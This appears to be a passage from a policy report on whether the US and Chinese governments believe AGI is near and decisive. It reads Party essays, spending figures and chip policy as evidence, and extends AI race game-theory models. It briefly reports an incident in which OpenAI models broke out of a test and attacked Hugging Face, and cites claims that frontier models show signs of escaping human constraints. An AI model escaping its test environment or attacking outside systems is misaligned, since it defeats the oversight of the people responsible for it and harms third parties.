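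Jamestown treats Wu's remark as a sign of what the Party-state believes, because under what Beijing calls its "new national system" the government builds computing centres and sets standards while companies are supposed to deliver the breakthroughs. This shows that the government and companies cooperate, but they could do so for different reasons. An official who wants smarter factories and a founder who wants superintelligence would both like more computing power, electricity and engineers. The official might approve the founder's data centre without having to decide whether AGI is near.

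The evidence best fits the view that China's companies are more convinced than the state that AGI is near and decisive. Sheehan's description of uncommitted leaders and Chorzempa's description of committed laboratories can then both be true. CSET's finding that the state funds AGI research is also consistent with this view, provided the state regards that research as a long-term bet. The view is weakened by how little outsiders know about what Xi and the Politburo say in private. Thompson notes that experts used to insist that neither China's government nor its laboratories were serious about AGI, but are now less certain.

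### An "intelligence explosion" in the Party's journal

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published 青原's article on governing AI across borders, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026). 青原 wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and even threaten human survival.

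The warning about a threat to survival takes up one sentence near the end of a long paragraph, after faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and weapons that choose their own targets. The author calls this threat more alarming than any of the others.

jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. Some readers may still take it as the journal's own view and see no change of policy in it. The byline doesn't settle the matter. 青原, or Qing Yuan, looks like a person's name, but Tsai and Kao, in *Secret Codes of Political Propaganda*, found that some Party units run writing teams that publish in Party journals under invented personal names. Insiders can tell from the name whose opinion they are reading. In 2010 the *People's Daily* ran a series of weighty official editorials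 under the similar name Zheng Qingyuan (郑青原), as China Media Project (2010) reported at the time. The resemblance makes a writing team plausible without identifying one.

Readers also disagree about the translation. The article uses 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*), which some Chinese readers take as a looser "intelligence burst", meaning a period in which AI advances very quickly. Another Chinese translation of "intelligence explosion" is 智能爆炸, which uses the word for a bomb exploding. The columnist 余 (2026), in *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究*, used it in August for the stage at which automated researchers make ten years of progress in one year or less. The *Qiushi* author could have used this term to refer unmistakably to runaway self-improvement.

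The rest of the article gives some support to the stronger translation. 青原 describes AI as able to improve through its own iterations, and says the most advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution that older methods of assessment can't predict. The translations differ on how the danger would arise, but in both 青原 thinks AI could threaten human survival.

The author argues that governance is too slow, because countries can spend years negotiating a single technical standard while the technology changes every few months. The author proposes speeding it up with better tools for detecting risks, emergency-response systems and safety lines that nobody may cross, but does not call for a pause, a slower pace or a limit on how capable models may become. In the author's view, AI must always remain under human control, but industry should have room to experiment. Cooperation should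 begin with less sensitive subjects that are far from frontier models, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. The article does not use the Chinese terms for AGI or superintelligence.

### Fear of losing control before hope of winning

Beijing may be growing more worried about C, the cost of lost control, without raising its estimate of W. In July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, *Qiushi*'s website had already published a commentary on the attack, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟, 2026). It explained the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the planet into paperclips, and cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that humans lose control completely. It also gave the sceptic Yann LeCun's reply, but concluded that more and more people regard the risk as real. 钟 wrote that the answer was to govern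 AI faster while developing it, and certainly not to refuse it. Neither this commentary nor the November article claims that the first country to build superintelligence would rule the others.

The payoffs from Roussel and colleagues show why a government with a high C and a low W would behave differently from one that thinks the winner takes everything. Suppose a government puts C at 20 and W at 0.2, and expects a 15 percent chance of catastrophe whichever side wins a race. Winning is then worth −2.15 to it and losing −2.32, a small difference. If its rival reached AGI safely, it would receive 0.8. Such a government should care far more about stopping a reckless race than about winning one.

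One reason to doubt that Beijing holds these beliefs is that the *Qiushi* warning also serves Chinese diplomacy. If no country can manage the danger alone, other countries have a reason to join the international bodies that China promotes. The same article also attacks American-style export controls and exclusive clubs. These aims could explain a general appeal for cooperation, but such an appeal could have cited deepfakes and attacks on power grids without mentioning human survival.

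Other state-controlled media have been both bolder and calmer. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) featured a *People's Daily* commentator interviewing Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences about superintelligence, under the headline "Better slow than sorry". In September, the *Beijing Youth Daily* ran a commentary, *最该被恐惧的，是手握“致命武器”的人*, in which 于 (2026) described anxiety about AI as strong in the West and weak in the East, and argued that people, not technology, have always caused humanity's disasters.

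Parts of the Chinese state may also have a higher W than the Party's essays suggest. According to The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024), China hopes that AI will give it an overwhelming military edge, and its military analysts discuss using AI to control the will of an enemy's top decision-makers. A general who expects such an edge has a reason to race even if the Party's theorists worry about losing control.

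Chinese leaders may also fear American AI more than their own. 于 attributes Chinese calm to a shared expectation that the state will correct any force that threatens society's basic welfare, and says that in America wealthy companies can get the government to do what they want. 钟 likewise presents the Hugging Face attack as an example of what happens when Washington leaves safety to the market. Leaders who agreed with them could believe that an uncontrolled AI might end humanity, but that it would almost certainly be American. They would then want American laboratories to slow down and see much less need to slow their own.

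## Reading a state's beliefs from its spending and plans

Speeches and essays leave much doubt about what either government believes, so analysts also look at what the two countries buy and build. But spending depends on means and constraints as well as beliefs. A country that spends little on frontier AI may doubt that AGI is near, or it may lack the money or be unable to get the chips.

Tencent, the company behind WeChat, shows how easily spending can mislead as a measure of belief. In the third quarter of 2025, its capital spending, which covers long-lived assets such as servers and buildings, fell 24 percent from a year earlier to 13 billion yuan. Management blamed the supply of AI chips and denied any change of strategy, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains*. In the third quarter of 2026, capital spending was 81.4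 billion yuan, as 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿* (2026) reported. Judged by spending alone, Tencent would have seemed to be losing interest in AI in 2025 and to have changed its mind by 2026.

### How much low spending proves

Bayes' rule specifies how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. The probabilities below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

Suppose an analyst starts with a 30 percent chance that Beijing is a believer, then observes modest spending on frontier AI. A doubter would show modest spending with probability 0.9. A believer who could buy anything it liked would show it with probability 0.1. So:

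P(believer, given modest spending) = (0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 4.5 percent

On these numbers the analyst could almost rule out a believer. But the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China for years, and a believer short of chips might show modest spending with probability 0.6:

P(believer, given modest spending) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 22 percent

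The same observation now lowers the analyst's estimate only from 30 percent to 22. A doubter is nine times as likely as an unconstrained believer to spend modestly, but only 1.5 times as likely as a constrained one. Export controls therefore make low spending weaker evidence of doubt. The better the controls work, the less Washington can learn about Beijing's intentions from what China builds, a drawback that their supporters seldom consider.

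Analysts can also easily count the same evidence more than once. They might list small computing clusters, low chip purchases and a focus on efficient models as three signs that China doubts AGI. If they treated each sign as separate evidence, one and a half times as likely from a doubter as from a believer, the probability that China is a believer would fall to about 11 percent. But a chip shortage would produce all three signs, so together they may be little stronger evidence than one alone.

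### The American and Chinese figures

By early 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced about $650 billion of spending for the year, according to Brookings. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculated that their combined guidance had reached $720–740 billion by October. The best Chinese equivalent is the capital spending of Tencent and Alibaba, which both publish quarterly accounts.

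| July to September 2026 | Capital spending | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Over $210 billion | Up 84% |
| Tencent | 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion) | Up 527% |
| Alibaba | 50.5 billion yuan (about $8 billion) | Up 60% |

The four American companies spent more than ten times as much as the two Chinese ones, although the Chinese total had almost tripled in a year.

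The largest omission is TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which publishes no accounts. Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported in May that the company was discussing capital spending of up to $70 billion for the year, more than double its 2025 spending. It was still only considering that figure in September, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026). If ByteDance spent $70 billion evenly over the year, the Chinese total for the quarter would rise from $20 billion to more than $37 billion, and the American lead would shrink from over ten times to between five and six times.

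The Chinese total also leaves out Huawei, the state telecom companies and publicly funded computing centres. It misses most of what Chinese companies pay to rent computing power abroad, since rent is usually a running cost. The American total has gaps too, such as Oracle's data centres.

The Chinese figures also include some spending that has little to do with AI. Tencent's capital spending covers land, offices and intellectual property as well as data centres, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500%* (2026). 虎嗅网's *阿里+腾讯，一个季度在AI上砸了1000亿* (2026) estimates that at least 80 percent of the two companies' spending in the previous quarter was for AI. It also quotes Alibaba attributing part of its spending increase to the timing of purchases and to higher component prices. Higher prices can raise a company's spending without giving it more computing power.

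Much of the gap in spending reflects how much money the companies have. *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (知叙, 2026) reports a comparison by the investment bank Jefferies of Chinese and American cloud companies in the second quarter of 2026. Capital spending was 25 percent of total revenue for the Chinese companies and 33 percent for the American ones. As a share of cloud revenue alone, it was 176 percent for the Chinese companies and 130 percent for the American ones. Chinese spending was unusually high that quarter, and over the previous four quarters it had grown 30 percent, compared with 76 percent for the American companies. Even so, the difference in spending relative to revenue is far smaller than ten to one.

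American companies can also raise money more easily. CSIS found that Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion at the start of 2026, about 27 percent of Nvidia's value. A Chinese founder as convinced about AGI as any American founder would still have had less to spend.

An analyst could also make the opposite mistake and read too much belief in AGI into the recent surge in Chinese spending. With the illustrative numbers above, a doubter spends heavily with probability 0.1 and a constrained believer with probability 0.4, so heavy spending would raise the chance that the state is a believer from 30 percent to 63 percent. But this assumes that heavy spending is rare without belief in AGI. If demand for AI services is high, companies will build data centres whatever their government thinks. If the probability of heavy spending is also 0.4 for a doubter, the surge should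 leave the analyst's estimate at 30 percent.

### Chips and computing capacity

Computing capacity is a better measure of a state's beliefs than spending, because it isn't affected by differences in price. A state that believed AGI was near and decisive would gather as many advanced chips as it could and concentrate them on training the next frontier model. A state that doubted this would want enough chips to run useful models, spread among many companies.

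The chip shortage can make a believer look like a doubter here too. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November that limits on advanced chips hold back every Chinese company, whether it builds computing capacity abroad or rents it. Tencent's next model may take longer as a result, according to 郑 (2026), in *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值*. But Lau said Chinese chips were good enough for running existing models. The shortage therefore hurts training more than everyday use and pushes Chinese companies towards the applications a doubter would have chosen anyway.

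Plans can shrink for the same reason. Alibaba's chief executive said in November that the company's plan for 20 gigawatts of capacity might get smaller until its own chips ship (Sean 2026, *Alibaba Cloud*). American companies have milder versions of the problem. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its expected spending by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity, which doesn't suggest a loss of faith in AI.

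A buyer's plans for spending without the constraint are more informative. ByteDance planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Nvidia could sell its H200 chip in China, according to a Reuters report cited in GMT8 Press' *ByteDance's Possible $70 Billion AI Capex Plan*. Beijing, by contrast, imposed its own import limits to favour Chinese chipmakers when Washington relaxed its limits on the H200, according to Brookings.

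The import limits are some of the best evidence that Beijing does not see AGI as both near and decisive. A government that expected the race to end in two or three years would probably buy every chip on offer and worry about its own industry later. But it might also accept a slower start to avoid depending on American chips if it expected Washington to cut off supplies again. That fear would have been reasonable, since by November Tencent's executives were answering questions about a new tightening of chip limits. The import limits therefore count against a belief that AGI will arrive very soon, and much less against a belief that it will arrive in ten years and be decisive.

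### Why company spending says little about Washington

The hundreds of billions being spent on AI in the United States come from shareholders, lenders and customers. In *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, Chittum (2026) found strong demand for AI alongside enormous spending in October's results from Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. These companies would have much the same reasons to build even if the president thought AGI was a fantasy. Their spending is about equally likely whether or not the US government believes AGI is near and decisive, so it is very weak evidence of what the government believes.

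Chinese company spending is slightly more informative about Beijing, because the state steers part of it. Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, reported that ByteDance has shifted its budget towards domestic chips, partly to heed Beijing's call. But that shift shows which chips Beijing wants companies to buy, which is mostly a matter of industrial policy.

The sacrifices Washington accepts are better evidence of what it believes. Export controls reduce American companies' sales and invite retaliation, so a government that doubted AI's importance would be less willing to impose them. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) attributes the Biden administration's emphasis on controls to an assumption that AGI was possible and that the consequences would be irreversible if China reached it first. By the same reasoning, relaxing the limits on the H200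 would suggest that the Trump administration is less convinced.

But Washington has constraints too. The bank's analysts note that it was reluctant to retaliate against China while American industry depended on Chinese critical minerals, and that AI companies lobbied against restrictions that reduced their revenue. Under these pressures, even an administration that thought AGI would be decisive might have relaxed the controls.

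### Budgets, procurement and power stations

State budgets should reveal more about a government's beliefs than company accounts do, because they record what the government chose to fund. A government that believed AGI was near and decisive would pay for things that investors won't, such as a secure training centre with no customers, and would cut other programmes to fund them. One that doubted this would leave frontier development to companies and spend on adoption. But central budgets miss a lot, since CSIS found that 80 percent of the competition for Chinese state support takes place at the local level, and both countries keep some security spending secret. Even published items can be ambiguous, because the same computing centre could train a frontier model or process hospital records.

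**Procurement** is what the armed forces and ministries buy. A government that believed AGI was near and decisive would reserve chips and electricity before it had a particular use for them, and would push its orders ahead of everyone else's. The priority rating that the US-China commission recommended in 2024 would have done this. A government that doubted it would wait for finished products, such as translation or logistics software, and buy those that passed a trial. Large orders can mislead, because any competent military now buys AI, and a large order for hacking tools may only mean that today's models are good at hacking. Small orders can mislead too, since a government that believes in AGI may see no need to buy what its companies are already building.

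Energy plans are even weaker evidence of what a state believes about AGI. A state that believed AGI was near and decisive would build power stations next to planned training centres before the chips arrived, while one that doubted it would build for factories, homes and electric cars. China produced 31.7 percent of the world's electricity in 2023, more than twice the American output, according to CSIS. It needs most of that for its ordinary economy, so a new Chinese reactor reveals very little about its views on AGI. The United States has changed its permit rules to get power to data centres faster, but this doesn't necessarily show greater urgency than China's, because a country with power to spare doesn't need an emergency measure, however strongly it believes in AGI.

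### Planning documents as cheap signals

A signal is weak evidence of a state's beliefs if an insincere state can send it as easily as a sincere one. Most official plans are signals of this kind. China's 2017 AI plan aimed to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. A government that believed AGI was near and decisive would set that goal, but so would one that doubted it and wanted a large software industry. If each would do so with probability 0.9, reading the plan should not change the 30 percent estimate. The American ambition to have the most powerful AI systems in the world is weak evidence for the same reason.

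Local documents are even weaker evidence of the state's beliefs, because cities use them to attract companies. The Inner Mongolian city of Ulanqab, home to a data-centre park in which Apple and Huawei have invested, hosted a competition for "general artificial intelligence" in December 2023 that drew more than 120 companies, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

A state can also easily leave AGI out of a plan, whatever it believes. A government that believes AGI is near and decisive might avoid the term so as not to alarm its rival, while one that doubts this might use the term to win foreign investment or frighten a legislature into providing funding. JPMorganChase points out that neither the two governments nor the companies under them have an incentive to disclose progress or constraints.

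Plans are more informative when someone must risk or give up something to carry them out. An analyst would learn something from a target that could end an official's career if missed, or from a decision to take money away from electric cars. The AI+ plan's milestones are less informative, because even an official who would be punished for missing one could pursue it without expecting AGI.

### Laboratories, researchers and a hidden programme

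Export controls distort a state's security measures less than its spending, because guards and travel rules don't require advanced chips. A state that believed AGI was near and decisive would protect its leading laboratories roughly as it protects weapons laboratories, by vetting staff, isolating networks and keeping trained models secret. A state that doubted this would leave security to the companies and let them publish what they liked. Brookings notes that most of China's leading models are free to download, which is hard to reconcile with a government that considers them decisive. But the government could still believe AGI was near and decisive if it thought today's models were too weak to matter, or if it wanted to win users abroad while it was behind. Tight security can also mislead, because companies guard their secrets against ordinary competitors too.

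A state's **treatment of researchers** can also indicate what it believes. A state that thinks AGI is near and decisive would discourage its best researchers from travelling, stop them publishing and gather them into one programme, while a state that doubts this would let them attend conferences and leave to found start-ups. According to Brookings, Chinese laboratories still publish technical reports that describe real innovations. This openness is stronger evidence of doubt than restrictions would be of belief, because governments also restrict scientists to prevent spying or to keep foreign companies from hiring them.

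Secrecy and low spending together would be the hardest case. A believer with a hidden programme would try to look like a doubter, with modest public budgets, plans about factories and diplomats who showed little interest in superintelligence. If it succeeded, it would show modest spending with probability 0.9, just as a doubter would, so observing modest spending would leave the analyst's estimate at 30 percent.

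A secret cluster's electricity use would not show up in China's national statistics. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each drawing 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, would use about 1,200 gigawatt-hours if it ran all year, or roughly one part in 8,000 of the electricity China generated in 2023. A satellite might pick out the building and its cooling equipment, but the site would look much like a commercial data centre.

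A secret programme would more likely be detected through what went missing. Chipmakers might produce more than their known customers received, or several well-known researchers might stop publishing in the same year without joining a company. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected a secret American bomb project partly because papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals. However, an analyst can take this reasoning too far and treat a lack of evidence as proof of concealment. China's best engineers and chips are also in companies that compete in public, so a large secret project would have to take both from them.

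Outsiders can also miss work that nobody is hiding. According to JPMorganChase, the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 revealed a much narrower gap between American and Chinese AI than many had expected. DeepSeek had by then been publishing its models and methods for more than a year.

### Separating a constrained believer from a doubter

The most useful observations are choices that a shortage of chips or money does not dictate:

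- **New supplies.** If Washington lifted its limits, or Chinese factories began making enough good chips, a constrained believer would put them into frontier training almost at once. A doubter would use most of them to run applications and would go on protecting its own chipmakers.
- **Rationing.** A believer would take scarce chips away from chatbots and online shops and pool them across rival companies for one large training run. A doubter would let each company serve its customers.
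- **A fall in demand.** 虎嗅网's article expects Chinese companies to reconsider their spending if growth in AI revenue reverses. A believing government would step in to keep frontier training going, whereas a doubter would let it shrink.
- **Closing up.** If several laboratories stopped releasing their best models in the same few months, and their researchers stopped travelling, a government decision would be more likely than a commercial one. If Chinese models drew level with the American frontier and still came out free to download, that would point to doubt.

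## Race models in which the rivals value the prize differently

When one government believes AGI is near and decisive and the other doubts it, what each does depends partly on what it expects the other to do. Game theorists have built several models to work out the outcome of an AI race, but most give both rivals the same beliefs. A model can show the effects of disagreement only if it gives each rival its own estimates.

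### Models with shared beliefs

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus that level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended; if it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus "enmity". Enmity plays much the same role as W, the winner's advantage.

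More enmity raises the risk of disaster. More surprisingly, so does more information, because teams that can see they are closely matched cut safety to get ahead. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows either capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both.

In this model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Roussel and colleagues allow it to be worse. They have two states choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. A racing state has a safety level s of 0.85, which gives the 15 percent chance of catastrophe, and a pausing state has s = 1. Pausing removes the risk but slows the state down. If both states pause, one of them still wins, safely.

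Besides W and C, the cost of lost control, the model has two variables. The capability gap, Δ, is the size of the leader's lead. Technological uncertainty, σ, is how easily luck can overturn that lead. When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. Its expected payoff is

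P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

where s is its own safety level and r is its rival's. The first bracket is the value of winning and the second the value of losing, each allowing for the chance that the winner loses control.

Comparing the payoffs from pausing and racing shows how high C must be before a state prefers to pause. Write L for the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and s for the safety level of a racing state:

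- **If the rival pauses,** pause when C is at least W × L × (1 − e^(−B)) / (1 − s) − 1.
- **If the rival races,** pause when C is at least W × L × s(e^B − 1) / (1 − s) − 1.

If σ = 0.2 and the United States leads by 0.1, then B is 0.75. The United States has a 62 percent chance of winning if both states do the same thing, 78 percent if it races alone and 44 percent if China races alone. With W = 1, a mutual pause is worth 0.62 to the United States. Racing alone raises its chance of winning to 78 percent, but a win by racing is worth only 0.85 − 0.15C. The two options are equally good at C = 0.33, so above that value the United States pauses if China does.

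| | Pauses against a pausing rival if C exceeds | Pauses against a racing rival if C exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **United States, W = 1** | 0.33 | 1.39 |
| **China, W = 1** | 1.19 | 2.94 |
| **China, W = 0.3** | −0.34 | 0.18 |

China's thresholds are higher at W = 1 because it is behind and would probably lose a safe contest, so it gains more by cutting corners. At W = 0.3 its first threshold is negative, so it pauses if its rival does, at any C.

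If both states have W = 1 and the same C, both race when C is below 1.19, face a trust dilemma when it is between 1.19 and 1.39, and pause when it is above 1.39. Roussel and colleagues also describe "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. When the two states share beliefs, Subversion requires a bigger gap between them than the one here.

### Five cases with separate beliefs

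Roussel and colleagues give both states the same W and C, and list differing beliefs about the cost as a subject for future work. This report extends their model by keeping their formulas but giving each state its own W and C. The states choose once, at the same time, and each knows what the other believes, except in case (d).

| Case | United States | China | Result | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
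| **(a)** | W = 1, C = 0.5 | W = 1, C = 0.5 | Both race | 15% |
| **(b)** | W = 1, C = 0.5 | W = 0.3, C = 0.5 | Both pause | 0% |
| **(c)** | W = 1, C = 0.5 | W = 0.3, C = 0.1 | Trust dilemma | 0% or 15% |
| **(d)** | As in (b), but thinks China's W is 1 | W = 0.3, C = 0.5 | Only the US races | 12% |
| **(e)** | W = 1, C = 1.3 | W = 1, C = 1.3 | Trust dilemma | 0% or 15% |

In case (a) the two states are equally convinced and equally worried. Their expected payoffs, with the American one first, are:

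| Case (a) | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 0.62, 0.38 | 0.40, 0.44 |
| **US races** | 0.60, 0.16 | 0.45, 0.25 |

China does better by racing whatever the United States does. The United States would rather pause if China paused, but it can see that China won't, so it races too. Both end up worse off than if both had paused. One state with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma is therefore enough to start a race.

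In case (b) China is a doubter. It expects to keep 70 percent of the value of winning even if it loses safely, so it has little reason to accept a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. It pauses no matter what the United States does. The United States has the same beliefs as in case (a), but it pauses too because its rival won't race.

In case (c), China doubts the danger as well as the prize. It still pauses if the United States does, but races if the United States races. The United States should pause only if it is at least 74 percent sure that China will, while China needs to be only about 7 percent sure that the United States will. Most of the work in reaching a pause would therefore be convincing the United States that China will pause.

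Case (d) is the same as case (b), except that the United States wrongly thinks China's W is 1. It therefore expects China to race, and races to keep up. The mistake lowers the United States' payoff only slightly, from 0.62 to 0.60, so it might never notice. China's payoff falls from 0.81 to 0.63, and the world faces a 12 percent risk of catastrophe that neither government wanted.

In case (e) both states are believers again, but each now thinks an uncontrolled superintelligence would do more harm than winning would do good. Joint restraint becomes possible even though neither state doubts the prize. The United States needs to be only 5 percent sure that China will hold back, while China, which is behind, needs to be 85 percent sure that the United States will.

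### Doubting the prize and doubting the danger

The ratio (1 + C)/W separates these cases, because a state in the model pauses when its ratio is above a threshold. The formula adds 1 to C because a state that wins by racing and then loses control forfeits the win as well as suffering the disaster. With the numbers above, the United States' threshold is 1.33 if China pauses and 2.39 if China races. China's thresholds are 2.19 if the United States pauses and 3.94 if it races. China's ratio is 1.5 in case (a), 5 in case (b), 3.7 in case (c) and 2.3 in case (e).

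Doubt about the prize lowers W, which raises the ratio and favours restraint, while doubt about the danger lowers C and has the opposite effect. We therefore can't predict what China would do from its scepticism about AGI without knowing which of the two it doubts. A government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction may doubt both, as in case (c).

A state can fare worst if it both believes in AGI and fears it. Suppose both states put W at 1, but the United States has C = 1.5 and China has C = 0.5. The United States then pauses regardless of what China does, and China races past it. This is the "Subversion" outcome, which could not occur with so small a lead if the two states shared the same beliefs. It is also what many Americans fear when they say that China won't slow down.

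Doubt about how likely a disaster is can do more harm than doubt about how bad it would be. Roussel and colleagues' model ties speed to risk, so a state that takes less risk also gains less speed. If a state instead believed that racing brought the full gain in speed with only a 3 percent chance of catastrophe, the United States would race against a pausing China unless its own C was above 5.6. Even a doubting China with W = 0.3 would race against a pausing United States unless its own C was above 2.3.

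That matters for case (b), whose good outcome depends on American caution as well as Chinese doubt. An American government with C = 0.2 would race even if China had already decided to pause. A government that called the danger a hoax would also race, because it would assign the danger a lower likelihood. Judging by the evidence from 2026, the assumption that the United States worries about losing control is at least as doubtful as the assumption that China's W is low.

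The result in case (b) also depends on the state of the race. If the American lead shrank from 0.1 to below about 0.06, the United States would race even though China paused. If σ fell from 0.2 to 0.1 because the route to superintelligence had become clearer, case (b) would become a trust dilemma. Both changes could easily happen as the technology matures, even if neither government changes its views.

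### Timelines and returns along the way

These formulas leave out when the prize arrives. The usual way to include timing is to discount future benefits. At 10 percent a year, a prize of 100 is worth 75 today if it is three years away and 24 if it is fifteen years away. A crash programme that cost 40 and secured the prize would therefore seem worthwhile to a rival that expects AGI in three years, but not to one that expects it in fifteen.

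The result depends heavily on the discount rate. At 3 percent the two values are 92 and 64, and both governments would pay. A finance ministry might use the higher rate, while a general staff might use the lower one or not discount at all.

Expecting AGI later does not by itself make a state more willing to pause. If the prize and the catastrophe are equally far off, discounting shrinks both in the same proportion and leaves W and C unchanged. But both become smaller relative to today's costs and profits, so a state that expects AGI later is less willing to pay for a race now and also less willing to give up current business for safety.

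*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, includes both timelines and current returns. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. The first to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected loss c.

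A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), and which game the countries are in depends on whether that gain is more than c. Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, so the gain is 12. If c is 8, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is 20, they are in a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

In RAND's model, neither country ever holds back alone. Once one country accelerates, both incur c regardless, so holding back only lowers the other's chance of being first. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a pause still helps because the risk depends on who wins, and a state that pauses and wins anyway has averted the catastrophe. So when a believer races, a doubter also races under RAND's assumptions but may hold back under Roussel and colleagues', as China does in case (d). RAND's assumption is more plausible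 if a country that races and falls behind can also cause a disaster, and theirs is more plausible if the first superintelligence determines everything that follows.

The second RAND model has many rounds, and in each there is some chance q that AGI arrives and ends the game. In a round without AGI, each country still earns a return on its AI work. Let g be the amount by which a country's return is higher at the baseline pace than if it accelerates alone. If each country chooses one pace for the whole game, restraint is stable when

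q/(1 − q) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < g

With c = 8, the bracketed term is 4. A country that sees a 10 percent chance of AGI per round will stick to the baseline if doing so earns it 0.44 more in the meantime, while a country that sees a 50 percent chance needs 4 more, nine times as much. RAND assumes that both countries share one estimate, but the formula shows why a country that expects AGI sooner is harder to hold to an agreement.

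Expecting AGI later can also make a country less likely to hold back. Suppose the danger outweighs the prize (c is 20), but accelerating is more profitable in the short run (g is −1). The country that expects AGI soon still keeps to the baseline. The country that puts the chance at 10 percent per round accelerates, because it gives more weight to this year's profits than to a remote disaster. A country that doubts AGI is near could therefore break a pause for purely commercial reasons.

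Abraham and colleagues consider a rule under which both countries keep to the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. In the prisoner's dilemma above (c = 8), if returns along the way are the same at any pace, this threat holds both back as long as the chance of AGI in each round is below two-thirds. Accelerating first benefits a country only if AGI arrives almost at once, while the race it provokes eventually brings the cost c. But neither country can punish a breach it doesn't detect, and the threat doesn't deter a country that thinks the next round is the last.

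### What each side knows about the other

Armstrong and his co-authors found that information could be dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, showed that this depends on how decisive a small lead is. In the earlier model, the highest score always wins. The 2023 model adds luck and a number, m, for decisiveness. When m is low, a weaker state may well win, and as m grows, even the slightest lead guarantees victory.

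Once states know each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, because the laggard sees little point, while those that are close cut safety drastically. With enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is the safer condition when m is below about 6 and the more dangerous one when m is above it. (Their m is the inverse of σ, so the five cases above, with σ = 0.2, have an m of 5.) Total ignorance, where a state doesn't even know its own capability, is always at least as safe as private knowledge.

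In the extreme case, where any lead guarantees victory, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by enmity. With enmity at 0.9 and a gap of 0.3, the leader takes a third of full precautions and the laggard takes about 3 percent. If the gap widens to 0.9, the leader takes full precautions.

Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state's belief about m probably depends on its beliefs about the pace of progress. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries kept publishing their fission results. Once the estimates had narrowed, the American government spent heavily to speed up the work.

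The model gives both states the same m, but a believer would put it high and a doubter low. The two could then react in opposite ways to the same news. If both learn that the gap is only a few months, the believer cuts safety, while the doubter expects luck to decide the contest anyway. Sharing information about capabilities, which diplomats tend to regard as harmless, might therefore calm one government and alarm the other.

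The outcome of a race also depends on whether each rival knows if the other has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that keep advancing until they choose to stop, and suggest that their model may also fit the United States and China. In the model, the risk of disaster depends only on the more advanced firm. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes past a certain level of technology, because the first to stop at that level knows its rival will follow.

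That level depends on how much relative position matters. In one of their examples, each firm's share of the profits depends on its lead. With standard values for the other parameters, the level is about 1.0 if the firms split the profits evenly regardless of who leads, and about 3.5 if shares respond strongly to a lead. Two rivals who doubt the prize would stop much earlier than two who believe in it.

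Suppose instead each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh find that with little trust, both firms race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race until disaster. With high trust, two rational firms almost never race forever. Better monitoring can backfire at moderate trust, because a firm that can quickly see when its rival stops is tempted to wait and stop second.

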